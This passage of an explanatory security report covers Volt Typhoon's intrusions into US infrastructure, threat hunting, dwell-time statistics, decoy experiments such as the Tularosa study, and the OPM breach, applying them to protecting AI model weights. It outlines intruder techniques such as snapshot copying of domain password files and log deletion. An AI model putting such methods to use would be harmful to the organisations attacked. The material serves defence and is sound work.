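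The second joint advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, followed on 7 February 2024. By then the US agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. They had also seen signs that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The confirmed victims were mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. In a press release from the US transport security agency (TSA, 2024), officials described a shift in Chinese activity from espionage to "pre-positioning", or gaining access now for use in a later conflict.

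The agencies inferred this aim from the group's behavior. A small water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government. After taking passwords, the intruders did little except study the network and return for fresh passwords. At one victim they probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. The documents they took included diagrams of electrical relays and switchgear. In one case they had reached one industrial control system and could have moved to a second. The evidence fits a plan for disruption well, but the advisory reports only that the group had access that could cause an outage.

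Defenders who find an intruder after three years can still prevent the harm if the intruder's aim is disruption. But an intruder who came to copy data may have finished long before then, as when source code was stolen from the network equipment maker F5.

### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon mostly lives off the land, meaning it uses tools already installed on the victim's machines and leaves little or no malware to find. CISA highlighted the technique when it announced the 2023 advisory, and the 2024 advisory describes the steps of a typical intrusion.

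The intruders first study the organization, including its IT staff and their habits. They break in through a flaw in a firewall, VPN gateway or similar device, and look for an administrator's password. At one victim, the firewall stored the login of a domain administrator. The intruders then connect through the victim's VPN, as an employee working from home would, and use Remote Desktop, the standard Windows tool for operating another computer, to reach a domain controller.

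On the domain controller, the intruders want the file that contains the hashed passwords of every account in the domain. Windows locks this file while the domain controller is running, so they use a built-in backup command to take a snapshot of the disk and copy the file from the snapshot, where it isn't locked. They probably crack the hashes on their own computers, where no one can count the wrong guesses. They can then log in as real employees.

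An administrator might run any of these commands on an ordinary day, so software that looks for known malware has little to find. CISA adds that the intruders searched Windows logs to learn when particular people logged in, and may have avoided using some stolen accounts outside working hours. They also deleted selected log entries.

At one water utility, which CISA does not name, the intruders moved over nine months from a file server to a domain controller and then to a server that managed the utility's virtual machines. On that server they listed the saved connections in PuTTY, a common program for logging in to other machines. The list included connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

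### Littleton, Massachusetts

The best-documented named victim is a utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton and Boxborough, two towns northwest of Boston. It generates no power. On the Friday afternoon before Thanksgiving in 2023, an FBI agent called to say that the utility was one of about 200 infrastructure organizations that Volt Typhoon had compromised. The American Public Power Association reports that Nick Lawler took the call, while The Record names David Ketchen, the assistant general manager. The agent wanted Lawler to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam and called the local FBI office. Agents from the FBI and CISA arrived on Monday.

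The utility had not noticed the intruders, although it was already installing sensors from Dragos, an industrial security company, on the network that runs its equipment. After the call, Dragos used the sensors to trace the intruders' movements and saw them using Remote Desktop and Windows file sharing close to the control systems.

According to CyberInsider, the intruders got in in February 2023 and kept their access for more than 300 days. Counting from 1 February, at most 289 days had passed by the Friday of the call, so the total seems to include time after the warning. By Lawler's account, officials from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, wanted to keep watching the intruders to learn their methods, which left the network vulnerable for about another month.

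SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reported that the intruders took information about the utility's control systems. Dragos says they took no sensitive customer data. Its account is a customer case study published to promote its products, but the claim is plausible because billing records would be of little use for disrupting a power supply.

The weaknesses were ordinary. An outside security contractor had not finished patching a firewall, the utility did not regularly change the passwords of key systems, and the network was flat, so anyone with an administrator's login could reach all of it. CISA's experts helped the utility build a new network that isolates its important parts from one another. Lawler said a small utility does not have the staff to do this alone. A year later, he reported no harm to the utility or its customers.

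### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic behind the KV-botnet, a collection of hacked home and office routers that the FBI disrupted in December 2023. The group already had a replacement, a relay network that the research team at Lumen, a US telecommunications company, first saw in November 2023 and tracked for three years. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), published on 28 October, describes the network.

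A Volt Typhoon session begins at a rented server outside the United States. The connection passes through hacked routers and modems abroad and leaves through a hacked device in the United States, so to the victim it looks like an American visitor. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* reports up to six relays between the operator and the victim, and between one and five victims per session. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, and the group could build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Afterwards the operators removed their tools and keys from the relays.

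Victims commonly share an intruder's network address so that others can block it. This does not work against single-use chains, because the address is out of use by the time anyone reads the warning. However, from early 2025 the group kept some business equipment as relays for one to three months, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*.

A single victim sees only the last relay, but Lumen could follow the chains because it carries a large share of internet traffic and could look for patterns across many connections. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that the search often felt like a wild goose chase before his team found a pattern it could reproduce.

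The group used Silent Train for its most sensitive work, including attacks that exploited at least four zero-days and probably a fifth. The four confirmed zero-days were in Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. Companies use such products to configure the links between their offices or to administer large numbers of computers, which makes them part of the control plane.

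Lateral movement from the bookkeeper's laptop at the hypothetical sensor company would take many steps, and each could alert someone. An intruder who takes over a management server can skip these steps, because the server already has a list of the machines, the authority to command them and a way to send them files. Like Orion, it is also allowed to communicate across the boundaries between segments. Each managed machine then receives the intruder's instructions from its usual source. Investigators working with Lumen found that the group had used management servers this way at several victims, and had sometimes erased the logs as well.

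An enclave for model weights therefore needs its own management system, unreachable from the internet, as well as its own identity provider.

Lumen's findings led to warnings to hundreds of victims, but Horka cautioned that they are not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity". In July 2025, senior NSA and FBI officials said that the group had "really failed" to persist in US networks, according to SC Media's *China-linked Salt Typhoon infiltrated state National Guard network*. Yet Dragos's annual report, according to a press account reposted by SoylentNews, describes a closely related group that was still breaking into US electric, oil and gas companies in 2025. The officials may have been right about the intrusions they knew of, but Silent Train was in use throughout.

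### A threat hunt, step by step

Threat hunting is searching a network for intruders who have not set off an alarm. Suppose the sensor company's security engineer reads the 2024 advisory and wonders whether Volt Typhoon, or a group with similar habits, is already in the company's network.

1. **Hypothesis.** The engineer needs a statement specific enough to test: in the past year, someone copied the password database from the domain controller and was not making a backup.
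2. **Logs.** Windows records when its database software creates, opens or closes a database file. CISA recommends these entries because they tend to stay on a machine longer than the security log. The engineer checks that they really go back a year.
3. **Baseline.** The company's backup program copies the same database at two every morning, under one account and into one folder. The engineer writes down this normal pattern.
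4. **Query.** A search for copies that differ from the pattern in time, account or folder returns four results.
5. **Triage.** The engineer compares each result with the record of Remote Desktop logins and asks the account's owner about it. Three copies came from an administrator who was testing new backup software. The fourth went to a temporary folder while the account's owner was on vacation, so the company opens an investigation.
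6. **Detection rule.** The engineer turns the query into a permanent alarm. The next unexpected copy will alert someone the same day.

A hunt that finds no intruder still produces a new detection rule. The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" was a rule of this kind that compared mailbox access with normal use.

Establishing a baseline is often the hardest part. CISA says that many organizations have never established what normal activity on their networks looks like, so they cannot tell an intruder's commands from an administrator's. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends stack ranking, in which the hunter counts how often something occurs across all machines and examines the rarest cases. A program that runs on sixty of the sensor company's sixty-five machines is probably standard software, while one that runs on a single machine deserves a look. An intruder who lives off the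 land uses common programs, so the hunter also has to count combinations, such as which accounts run the backup command and on which machines.

### Where a hunt cannot look

Edge devices, such as firewalls, VPN gateways and routers, often lack the evidence that hunters need to test a hypothesis. They don't have the usual detection software or much storage, and Kutscher notes that the malware on them may exist only in memory. An intruder on such a device can also record passwords and other data passing through it, and may never need to touch a server where the company keeps better logs.

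Short log retention is a second problem. Mandiant puts the average BRICKSTORM intrusion at 393 days, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days would have records of only the last 23 percent of an average intrusion. At Littleton, 90 days of logs at the time of the FBI's call would have gone back only to August, six months after the intruders got in.

Mandiant notes that organizations without older records may have to assume and disclose the worst case. An owner of model weights without them could find and remove an intruder but never learn whether it had taken a copy.

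Mandiant advises companies to send logs to a central store as soon as they are created and to keep them for much longer than 90 days. The store should also raise an alarm when a device stops sending logs, since an intruder may have switched logging off. For edge devices, another machine can record the traffic on either side. That record may show a firewall opening connections that a firewall does not need, but it will not show what the intruder did on the device.

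### What dwell-time figures leave out

Mandiant's median dwell times of 14 days overall and 122 for espionage can suggest that most intruders do not last long. The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024, and the median for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, was also 122. ZeroHunt, quoting press coverage of the same report, gives about 9 days when the victim's own monitoring found the intrusion and a median of 25 when an outsider reported it. BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days is not directly comparable with the medians because a few very long intrusions can raise an average.

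All of these figures cover only intruders who were found. Suppose nine intruders enter different companies on the same day. The companies discover five of them, after 5, 10, 14, 60 and 120 days, and never discover the other four, who all stay longer than 120 days. The published median will be 14 days, but the median for all nine is 120 days.

The bias also makes trends hard to interpret. If one company improves its hunting and finds a sixth intruder after five years, the published median rises from 14 days to 37, even though defense has improved. Part of the rise from 11 to 14 days may have a similar cause, since Mandiant attributes it largely to more cases of espionage and North Korean workers. The figures also cover only cases that Mandiant investigated, which are unlikely to include a small utility that has never suspected an intrusion.

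A company that has found no intruder can therefore learn very little from the median about how long an undiscovered one might have been there. The five years in the Volt Typhoon advisory is a better guide to how long an intruder could stay, though it doesn't show how long is typical.

### How much a clean hunt proves

A clean hunt lowers the chance that an intruder is present, but often by less than people expect. If 20 of 100 companies like the sensor company have an intruder, and each company runs a hunt that finds an intruder half the time and never raises a false alarm, the hunts will find 10 intruders and miss 10. The other 90 companies get a clean result, but 10 of them still have an intruder, so a clean result lowers a company's chance of having one from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

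Now the 90 companies hunt again with a method independent of the first, so it too has an even chance of finding each remaining intruder. They find 5 of the 10. Of the 85 companies with two clean results, 5, or about 6 percent, still have an intruder.

This improvement occurs only if the second hunt can find what the first one missed. Suppose instead that 8 of the original 20 intruders are on VPN gateways that neither hunt can examine, and that each hunt finds five-sixths of the other 12. The first hunt again finds 10 and leaves 11 percent. But of the 10 intruders it missed, 8 are on the gateways, where the second hunt cannot find them either.

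| Clean hunts so far | Chance of an intruder, independent hunts | Chance of an intruder, hunts that cannot see the gateways |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Two | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Three | 3.0% | 9.1% |

Repeating the second kind of hunt never lowers the chance below 9.1 percent, because the 8 intruders on the gateways remain among 88 companies. Hiring a different firm doesn't help if it reads the same logs. A company would learn more from a new kind of evidence, such as a recording of the gateway's traffic or a warning from a carrier like Lumen. At Littleton, the warning came from the FBI, which did not depend on the utility's own alarms.

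The 20 percent and the even chance of detection are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate either. It can test its chance of detection by having a red team leave traces for the hunters to find, although a state intruder may hide better than the red team. A clean result can also be out of date the next day if someone breaks in.

### Evict at once, or map the intrusion first

When a hunt finds an intruder, defenders disagree about how soon to act. One view is that they should first identify every machine and account the intruder controls. If the intruder has four ways in and the defenders close three, the intruder comes back through the fourth and knows that someone is watching. CISA has warned that administrators who rush to fix a machine can destroy evidence in its memory. According to TechTarget, it added that they may prompt the intruder to hide or do more damage. After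 SolarWinds, CISA (2021) told agencies to define the true scope of the intrusion before evicting anyone, and to carry out the steps in order. It said an incomplete effort could leave the intruder in place undetected for a long time.

The argument for acting at once is that the intruder keeps access while defenders map the intrusion. In 2024, CISA advised Volt Typhoon's victims to assume that the group had every password in the domain, and to immediately disconnect the network from the internet and reset every account. One account, whose password Windows uses to protect login tickets, needs two resets. Windows keeps that account's previous password as well as its current one, so the stolen password could still work after a single reset.

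Victims that assume the worst have less need to trace everywhere the intruder has been, but their response can be disruptive. A water company may not be able to disconnect its systems without interrupting essential work, and it may still miss a backdoor on a router. CISA therefore also tells victims to check the settings of their network devices. If they must avoid alerting the intruder, for example to gather intelligence, CISA allows them to reduce the privileges of affected accounts instead of revoking them.

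Another month of observation at Littleton could teach the government something useful to the other 200 or so victims, but Littleton bore most of the risk because its network stayed open. The utility reported no harm from the delay, though one case can't show that waiting is safe. Watching an intruder also doesn't guarantee that defenders will find everything. In 2014 the US government's personnel agency watched one intruder before evicting it and missed a second.

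In 2025, CISA released a tool for planning how to evict intruders. Even experienced organizations find it difficult to put the steps in order, according to Jermaine Roebuck, who led threat hunting at the agency at the time. MeriTalk reported that the tool includes a template for Volt Typhoon.

The danger of waiting is easier to calculate for model weights. At about 6 megabits per second, an intruder could copy the two terabytes from the earlier example in a month, and that traffic might not stand out on a busy connection. The owner should probably block every route by which the weights could leave before mapping the rest of the intrusion, even if this alerts the intruder. The owner may lose some evidence, but that would be less harmful than losing the model during a month of observation.

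## Experiments with decoys against professional attackers

Threat hunters struggle to tell an intruder's commands from an administrator's because both use the same tools. A decoy is a fake machine, account or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so there is very little ordinary activity to mistake for an intruder's. Deception is one of NIST's fourteen techniques, and researchers have tested it on professional attackers in controlled experiments.

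### Kinds of decoy and the value of an alert

CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys in September 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (2026) defines a honeypot as a fake machine or service, a honeytoken as a fake file, record or password, and a breadcrumb as a clue that leads an intruder to either one.

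The sensor company could set up a file server called "designs-archive" that holds nothing real and save a connection to it on the technicians' machines. It could also leave the password of an unused administrator account in an old script. Attackers look in such places. Volt Typhoon listed the saved connections at a water utility, and CISA's red team found working passwords in a forgotten file.

A decoy's advantage comes from base rates. Suppose the sensor company's machines make 10,000 connections a day, and an intruder makes ten connections on each of ten days in the year. An anomaly detector flags 80 percent of the intruder's connections and 1 percent of everyone else's. Over the year it raises 80 true alerts and about 36,500 false ones, so about one alert in 457 is real.

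Now suppose that only two of the intruder's hundred connections go to the decoy server, and that four employees connect to it by mistake during the year. The decoy raises six alerts, and one in three is real. A company with sixty laptops can easily investigate six alerts a year but not the detector's hundred a day, even though the detector caught forty times as many of the intruder's connections.

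The number of innocent contacts stays this low only if the company exempts its vulnerability scanner and similar programs, which contact every machine they find. An intruder who steals the scanner's login, as CISA's red team did at the federal agency, may be exempt too.

### The Tularosa study

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the NSA, began with a small pilot, described in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022). A three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team did not know that 19 percent of the machines were decoys. It targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, and 83 percent of its exploits (attacks on software flaws) hit decoys. When the exploits failed, the attackers blamed their typing or their tools. But the pilot had no comparison group, and the same three people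 took part every time.

The Tularosa study came next, with 139 professional red teamers hired from US companies. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes its design. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results for 123 of the participants, excluding the others mostly because of data problems and a session that started late. On average, participants had eight years of experience in security and four in breaking into networks, and rated their own skill at network penetration at 2.9 out of 5. They may not have been as skilled as a state's best hackers.

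Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical simulated company network of 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. Each played a member of an advanced hacking group that already had a foothold and had to find valuable targets without compromising later operations. This scenario matches the assume-breach premise that the attacker is already inside the network.

For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered network scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to exploit them or log in to them failed. Separately, the researchers told about half of the participants, "There may be deception on the network." The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four resulting groups. They recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screens, and participants reported their findings by chat as they worked.

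| Measure | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attacks on real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
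| Valuable files copied out | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful exploits than those who did not. The paper gives a combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which cannot be right if their separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9, but the difference is large either way.

Of the experiment's measures, copying out valuable files most closely resembles the theft of a secret. Thirteen of 63 participants did this when there were no decoys, compared with six of 60 when there were. If decoys made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5.5 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The paper's discussion nevertheless calls the difference significant.

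Decoys did better at detection. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. The first alert came after an average of 21 minutes for participants who weren't warned of deception and 12 minutes for those who were. Participants typically took more than two hours to use Metasploit, the most popular attack tool in the study, against a real machine, so a defender watching for alerts would have had time to act.

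Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52 percent contained a decoy's, about the share expected if participants could not tell the 50 decoys from the 50 real machines. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy, and that participant also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Several features of the study probably made the decoys look more effective than they are. More than half of the participants normally spend a week or more on such a job, but here they had a day. They faced no live defenders and no consequences, so they had little reason to be quiet, and a single packet sent to a decoy was enough to raise an alert. The decoys also doubled the number of machines to search, and 50 extra real machines might have slowed people down too. The researchers usually put everyone in a session into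 the same group, so one unusual session could look like an effect of the decoys. On the other hand, these decoys were simple, and more elaborate ones, which let an attacker appear to succeed, might waste more time.

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found a similar effect with a different method. Their software intercepted certain commands on a machine and returned false answers. With it running, fewer participants completed an assigned exfiltration task, and those who did took longer.

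### Telling attackers about the decoys

Participants who faced decoys and had been warned of deception made the least progress on every measure in the table. They aimed Metasploit at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who faced decoys without a warning, and set off 63 percent more decoy alerts. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. The warning seems to have led some participants to search for the deception, and one wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

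Only 11 of the 30 participants with a warning tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 without one. The paper treats the extra targeting as wasted effort and the fewer logins as slower progress, so a change in either direction counts in favor of the decoys. The drop in logins could also mean that the warning made people more careful.

On a network without decoys, telling attackers that there might be deception had no statistically significant effect on their performance. The average number of reported successes fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but the difference could be due to chance. Some participants blamed decoys that did not exist. One reported that the network "was filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on dead ends.

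The warning may have been too vague to work. Participants' answers were scored from 1 to 5 for belief in deception, and those who had received the warning averaged 3.2 while the others averaged 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance. In the pilot's third round, Ferguson-Walter's team gave a specific but false warning about decoys. The attackers spent a lot of time looking for them and never concluded that there were none. A company might therefore benefit from convincingly pretending to have decoys, but the evidence for real decoys is much better.

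### The UK's deception trials

The NCSC has tried decoys outside the laboratory, with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers. According to UKAuthority, the NCSC wanted to find out whether decoys uncover intruders who are already inside, whether they keep finding new ones, and whether attackers change their behavior when they know decoys are in use across the country.

The findings so far mostly concern how hard decoys are to run. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key to combating hackers*, most organizations thought decoys could offer real value, particularly for detecting new threats. But the trials lacked measures of outcomes, so they cannot show, for example, how many intruders the decoys caught that other tools missed. The NCSC also warned that badly configured decoys can miss threats, create a false sense of security or give attackers a way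 in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90 percent of organizations prefer not to advertise their decoys, although the NCSC sees evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know decoys are in use. The agency plans a much larger deployment, including 20,000 simple decoys on internal networks and two million honeytokens. That should produce more data, but the NCSC will still need to agree with participants on what counts as success.

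### Decoys against AI attackers

*Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* argues that decoys may become more valuable as AI speeds up attacks. AI can find software flaws faster than companies can patch them, and a decoy can reveal an intruder who came in through an unpatched flaw. The argument is reasonable, but the paper does not measure how AI models behave when they encounter a decoy.

Some of the Tularosa results should carry over to AI attackers, because a model that scans a network receives the same false answers as a person. The effects of frustration and self-doubt may not carry over. An hour wasted on a decoy would cost an AI attacker only about $11 at the median price and speed in AISI's Zero Energy tests, and the attacker could run several copies of the model at once.

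The alert is probably worth more than the delay. A model that can take over a network in five hours leaves analysts little time to sort through a hundred anomalies. Since decoy alerts are less often false, a company can more safely let a program disconnect any machine that touches a decoy. At the sensor company, this would interrupt four innocent employees a year, whereas doing the same for every anomaly would cause about a hundred interruptions a day. But an intruder who recognizes a decoy could deliberately touch it from an important server to get that server disconnected.

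Researchers could test this on a simulated network such as Zero Energy, with and without decoys. The most useful measurement would be how often the model touches a decoy before it reaches its target. In some runs, researchers should warn the model about decoys, since a real attacker could also warn it.

### Intruders who touch little

The final round of Ferguson-Walter's pilot gives some idea of what a patient state intruder might do instead of scanning a whole network in the first twenty minutes. The red team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material in advance. It still found the decoys harder to identify than expected, but it now knew what raised an alert. It avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network.

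Ferguson-Walter counts this as a partial win for the defenders, because a slower attacker gives them more time. The extra time helps only if they are looking for the intruder by means other than the decoys.

More decoys help against an intruder who touches only a few machines. If an intruder at the sensor company picks three machines at random, the chance of hitting at least one decoy is about 20 percent with five decoys among the 65 real machines, and about 88 percent with 65 decoys. But real intruders rarely choose at random. Volt Typhoon studies an organization and its staff before breaking in. Storm-0558 went straight to the mailboxes of particular officials, so it probably would not have opened a decoy mailbox for an invented diplomat.

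Breadcrumbs answer this objection better than more fake machines would. Even an intruder who knows which system to target needs a password or a route to it, and may pick up a false one while looking. Breadcrumbs fail against an insider like Linwei Ding, who already had access to the files he wanted.

Decoys also need upkeep. Attackers may recognize a fake server that still looks like last year's machines, and staff have to know what to do when an alert arrives. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* attributes the slow adoption of decoys partly to this work, quoting a Forrester analyst who called them "just something else on their network that they have to deal with." CISA advises organizations to start small, with fake credentials and files that existing security tools can monitor, and to keep the list of decoys outside the production network. The red team could have read such a list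 at the federal agency, where staff discussed active investigations through compromised accounts.

### A decoy copy of model weights

CISA recommends placing decoys near resources that an intruder might value, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. The owner of a model could store a fake two-terabyte weight file beside the real one. No program would load it, so any attempt to open it would be suspicious.

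From an alert on this file, the owner would learn which account and machine the intruder was using, and that the intruder was after the model. If the two files looked alike, an intruder would have a 50 percent chance of copying the fake first and wasting 44 hours. With nine fakes, the chance would be 90 percent.

A file of random numbers might not fool a thief for long, because trained weights have statistical patterns that can be checked in a small sample. The weights of an old or deliberately damaged model would be more convincing, but they could reveal something about how the company builds its models. If the thief later offered the decoy model to the public, the company might recognize its answers and learn of the theft.

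A decoy weights file does not stop an intruder who finds out which file is real. The inference servers have to load the real weights, so an intruder can identify the file from their settings. An intruder who has taken over the inference program does not need to open a file, so the decoy will raise no alert while the intruder steals the model.

The owner would do better to put some decoys earlier on the route, such as a false login for the key store on the administrators' machines. An intruder who tried it would trigger an alarm before reaching the weights. If a person or program acted on the alarm at once, the owner could block outgoing traffic before any copying began.

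## The US personnel records theft and losses that cannot be reversed

In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, kept the files from background checks on people who had applied for federal jobs and security clearances. That spring OPM found an intruder on its network, watched it for two months and expelled it before it could reach those files. A second intruder had already got in and went on to copy records on 21.5 million people. Containing one intrusion out of two might be tolerable for a service that engineers can repair, but the stolen files are still useful to whoever has them.

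### One intruder expelled, another missed

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the earliest known access to July 2012. Investigators learned of it only from malware they found in 2015. On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that someone outside the agency had noticed data leaving OPM's network. OPM had only begun logging traffic in and out of the network that month. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that nobody will ever know everything the intruders took.

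OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder, which the committee calls X1, to learn what it was after. According to the committee's account, quoted in Krebs on Security (2016), X1 copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files during this time. A witness told the committee that such documents could contain the names of accounts and machines. OPM then saw X1 load keystroke-logging software onto the computers of several database administrators. On 27 May, 68 days after the warning, OPM expelled X1 in an operation it called the "Big Bang".

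Twenty days before the Big Bang, another intruder, X2, had logged in as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that ran background checks for OPM. OPM did not notice, and the Big Bang left X2's access intact. The dates below come from the committee and an official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logs in with KeyPoint credentials and plants a backdoor |
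| June 2014 | X2 reaches servers used for background checks, and probably OPM's mainframe |
| 3 July to August 2014 | X2 copies the background files |
| October 2014 | X2 moves into an Interior Department data center that holds OPM's personnel records |
| December 2014 | X2 copies the personnel records |
| About 26 March 2015 | X2 copies fingerprints |
| 15 April 2015 | OPM notices X2's traffic |

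In July 2014, after the press reported the first intrusion, OPM said that no personal information had left its network. X2 began copying the background files that same month.

X2 had been inside OPM's network for 343 days when OPM found it. According to a May 2016 letter from Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, a contract engineer named Brendan Saulsbury saw two servers contacting an outside address. The program responsible posed as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM did not use. Saulsbury found it with the help of security products that OPM had recently installed. Later reports credited the discovery to a vendor that demonstrated its product at OPM the following week, but Cummings concluded that OPM had found the malware five or six days before the demonstration.

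Based on the intruders' malware and methods, the committee thought X1 was probably the Axiom Group and X2 probably Deep Panda, according to Federal News Network. Security companies have tied both groups to China, though the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, named no country. In *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the committee's Republican majority found that the intrusions were "likely connected and possibly coordinated". If so, the manuals that X1 took may have helped X2 find the files.

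The committee's majority called the theft preventable. It argued that requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins would have shut X2 out. Federal rules had long required this, but OPM adopted it only in early 2015. To stop X2, the requirement would probably have had to be in force by 7 May 2014, because X2 planted a backdoor soon after its first login and may not have needed to log in remotely again. The committee's Democrats put more of the blame on contractors such as KeyPoint, according to CyberScoop.

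### What X2 took

The 21.5 million people in the background records included 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners, according to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*. The personnel records covered 4.2 million people. About 3.6 million people were in both sets, so the two sets covered 22.1 million people in total.

A background file can include a person's Social Security number, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and treatment for mental illness. Some files also contain fingerprints. Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015) reported the government's first count of 1.1 million sets of prints, but OPM later raised the figure to 5.6 million. Even after the intruder was gone, OPM needed time to learn how much it had lost.

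### The four resiliency goals applied to a secret

NIST's four goals (anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt) suit a service better than a secret, and the OPM case shows where the difference lies.

The Office of Personnel Management's inspector general had warned about the agency's security for years, so it had reason to expect an attack. Anyone whose background it had checked since 2000 was very likely to be in the stolen records. According to Dark Reading, Representative Jason Chaffetz said the theft affected even some people who had applied for jobs in the mid-1980s and were never hired. Moving old files offline would have put fewer people at risk, although investigators would have had to wait longer for a file they needed.

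The committee's timeline lists no interruption of OPM's work while the data was being stolen, so the agency withstood the attack well in the sense that its services kept running. But withstanding an attack on secret data also requires keeping the intruder away from the data. OPM had 57 days to do that, from X2's login on 7 May to the first copying of background files on 3 July.

Recovery, one of the goals of cyber resiliency, cannot make stolen data secret again. Ross and colleagues compare a resilient system to the human body, which fights off infections and repairs injuries. But X2 copied OPM's files and left the originals in place, so OPM had nothing to restore from a backup, and a backup could not remove the copies from someone else's computer. If X2 had instead altered the files, for example by granting someone a security clearance, an untouched backup could have helped OPM find and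 reverse the change.

After the theft, the government could offer compensation and protection against fraud. It signed two contracts for identity protection, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). A court settlement made $63 million available, but just over 5,000 people received a total of $4.8 million. OPM declined to extend the protection beyond ten years, citing its cost and the very low number of claims. Few claims would be expected if the thief wanted intelligence rather than money. In that case, the contracts mostly insured people against a risk of fraud that the theft had done little to increase.

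Adapting after a theft protects future secrets but does not change what the thief already has. By June 2016 OPM had introduced a second login check for all users and limited remote access to government computers, according to the House Oversight Committee. OPM had also installed software to stop Social Security numbers from leaving the network without permission. Such software can recognize a nine-digit number but may miss one in a file that the intruder has encrypted.

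However, agencies can sometimes make a stolen secret less useful. The committee recommended that they use Social Security numbers less, and a stolen number does less harm if it no longer helps to prove who someone is. Adapting was harder for the CIA. It ran its own background checks, so its officers who posed as State Department staff were missing from OPM's files. China could have looked for them by comparing the files with a list of embassy staff. Krebs on Security, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing. This limited the harm, but the CIA lost the work those officers did there.

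NIST does address the loss of secrets. Ross and colleagues refer readers to the first volume of the same series for protection against the loss of assets, including data and intellectual property, and SP 800-172 focuses on protecting the information itself.

### Classifying secrets by what the owner can do after a theft

The intruders at OPM took secrets of three kinds, which differ in what their owner can do once they are gone.

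| Kind of secret | Taken from OPM | Other examples | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable | Applicants' passwords | Signing keys | Cancel it and issue a new one |
| Losing value with time | Manuals about OPM's systems | Business plans, lists of unpatched flaws | Change what it describes before the thief can use it |
| Permanent | Fingerprints, medical and family histories | Identities of informants | Limit the harm |

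Revoking a password or key prevents only its later use. OPM told applicants to change any password they had also used elsewhere, which protects those accounts from later logins but cannot undo a login that has already happened. When Microsoft revoked its stolen signing key, the intruders had already read thousands of emails.

Even a secret that loses value over time can do great damage soon after it is stolen. OPM could make the stolen manuals obsolete by rebuilding its network, but X2 was copying the background files within about four months of the first warning that data was leaving. A list of unpatched flaws similarly loses value with each flaw the owner fixes, so the owner has to fix them before the thief uses them.

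Permanent secrets last as long as the people or facts they describe. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, expected OPM's data to stay useful until the people in it "age off", according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. "There's no fixing it," he said. Some records may even become more valuable. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* that someone who was a junior employee in 2015 may since have moved into a more sensitive job.

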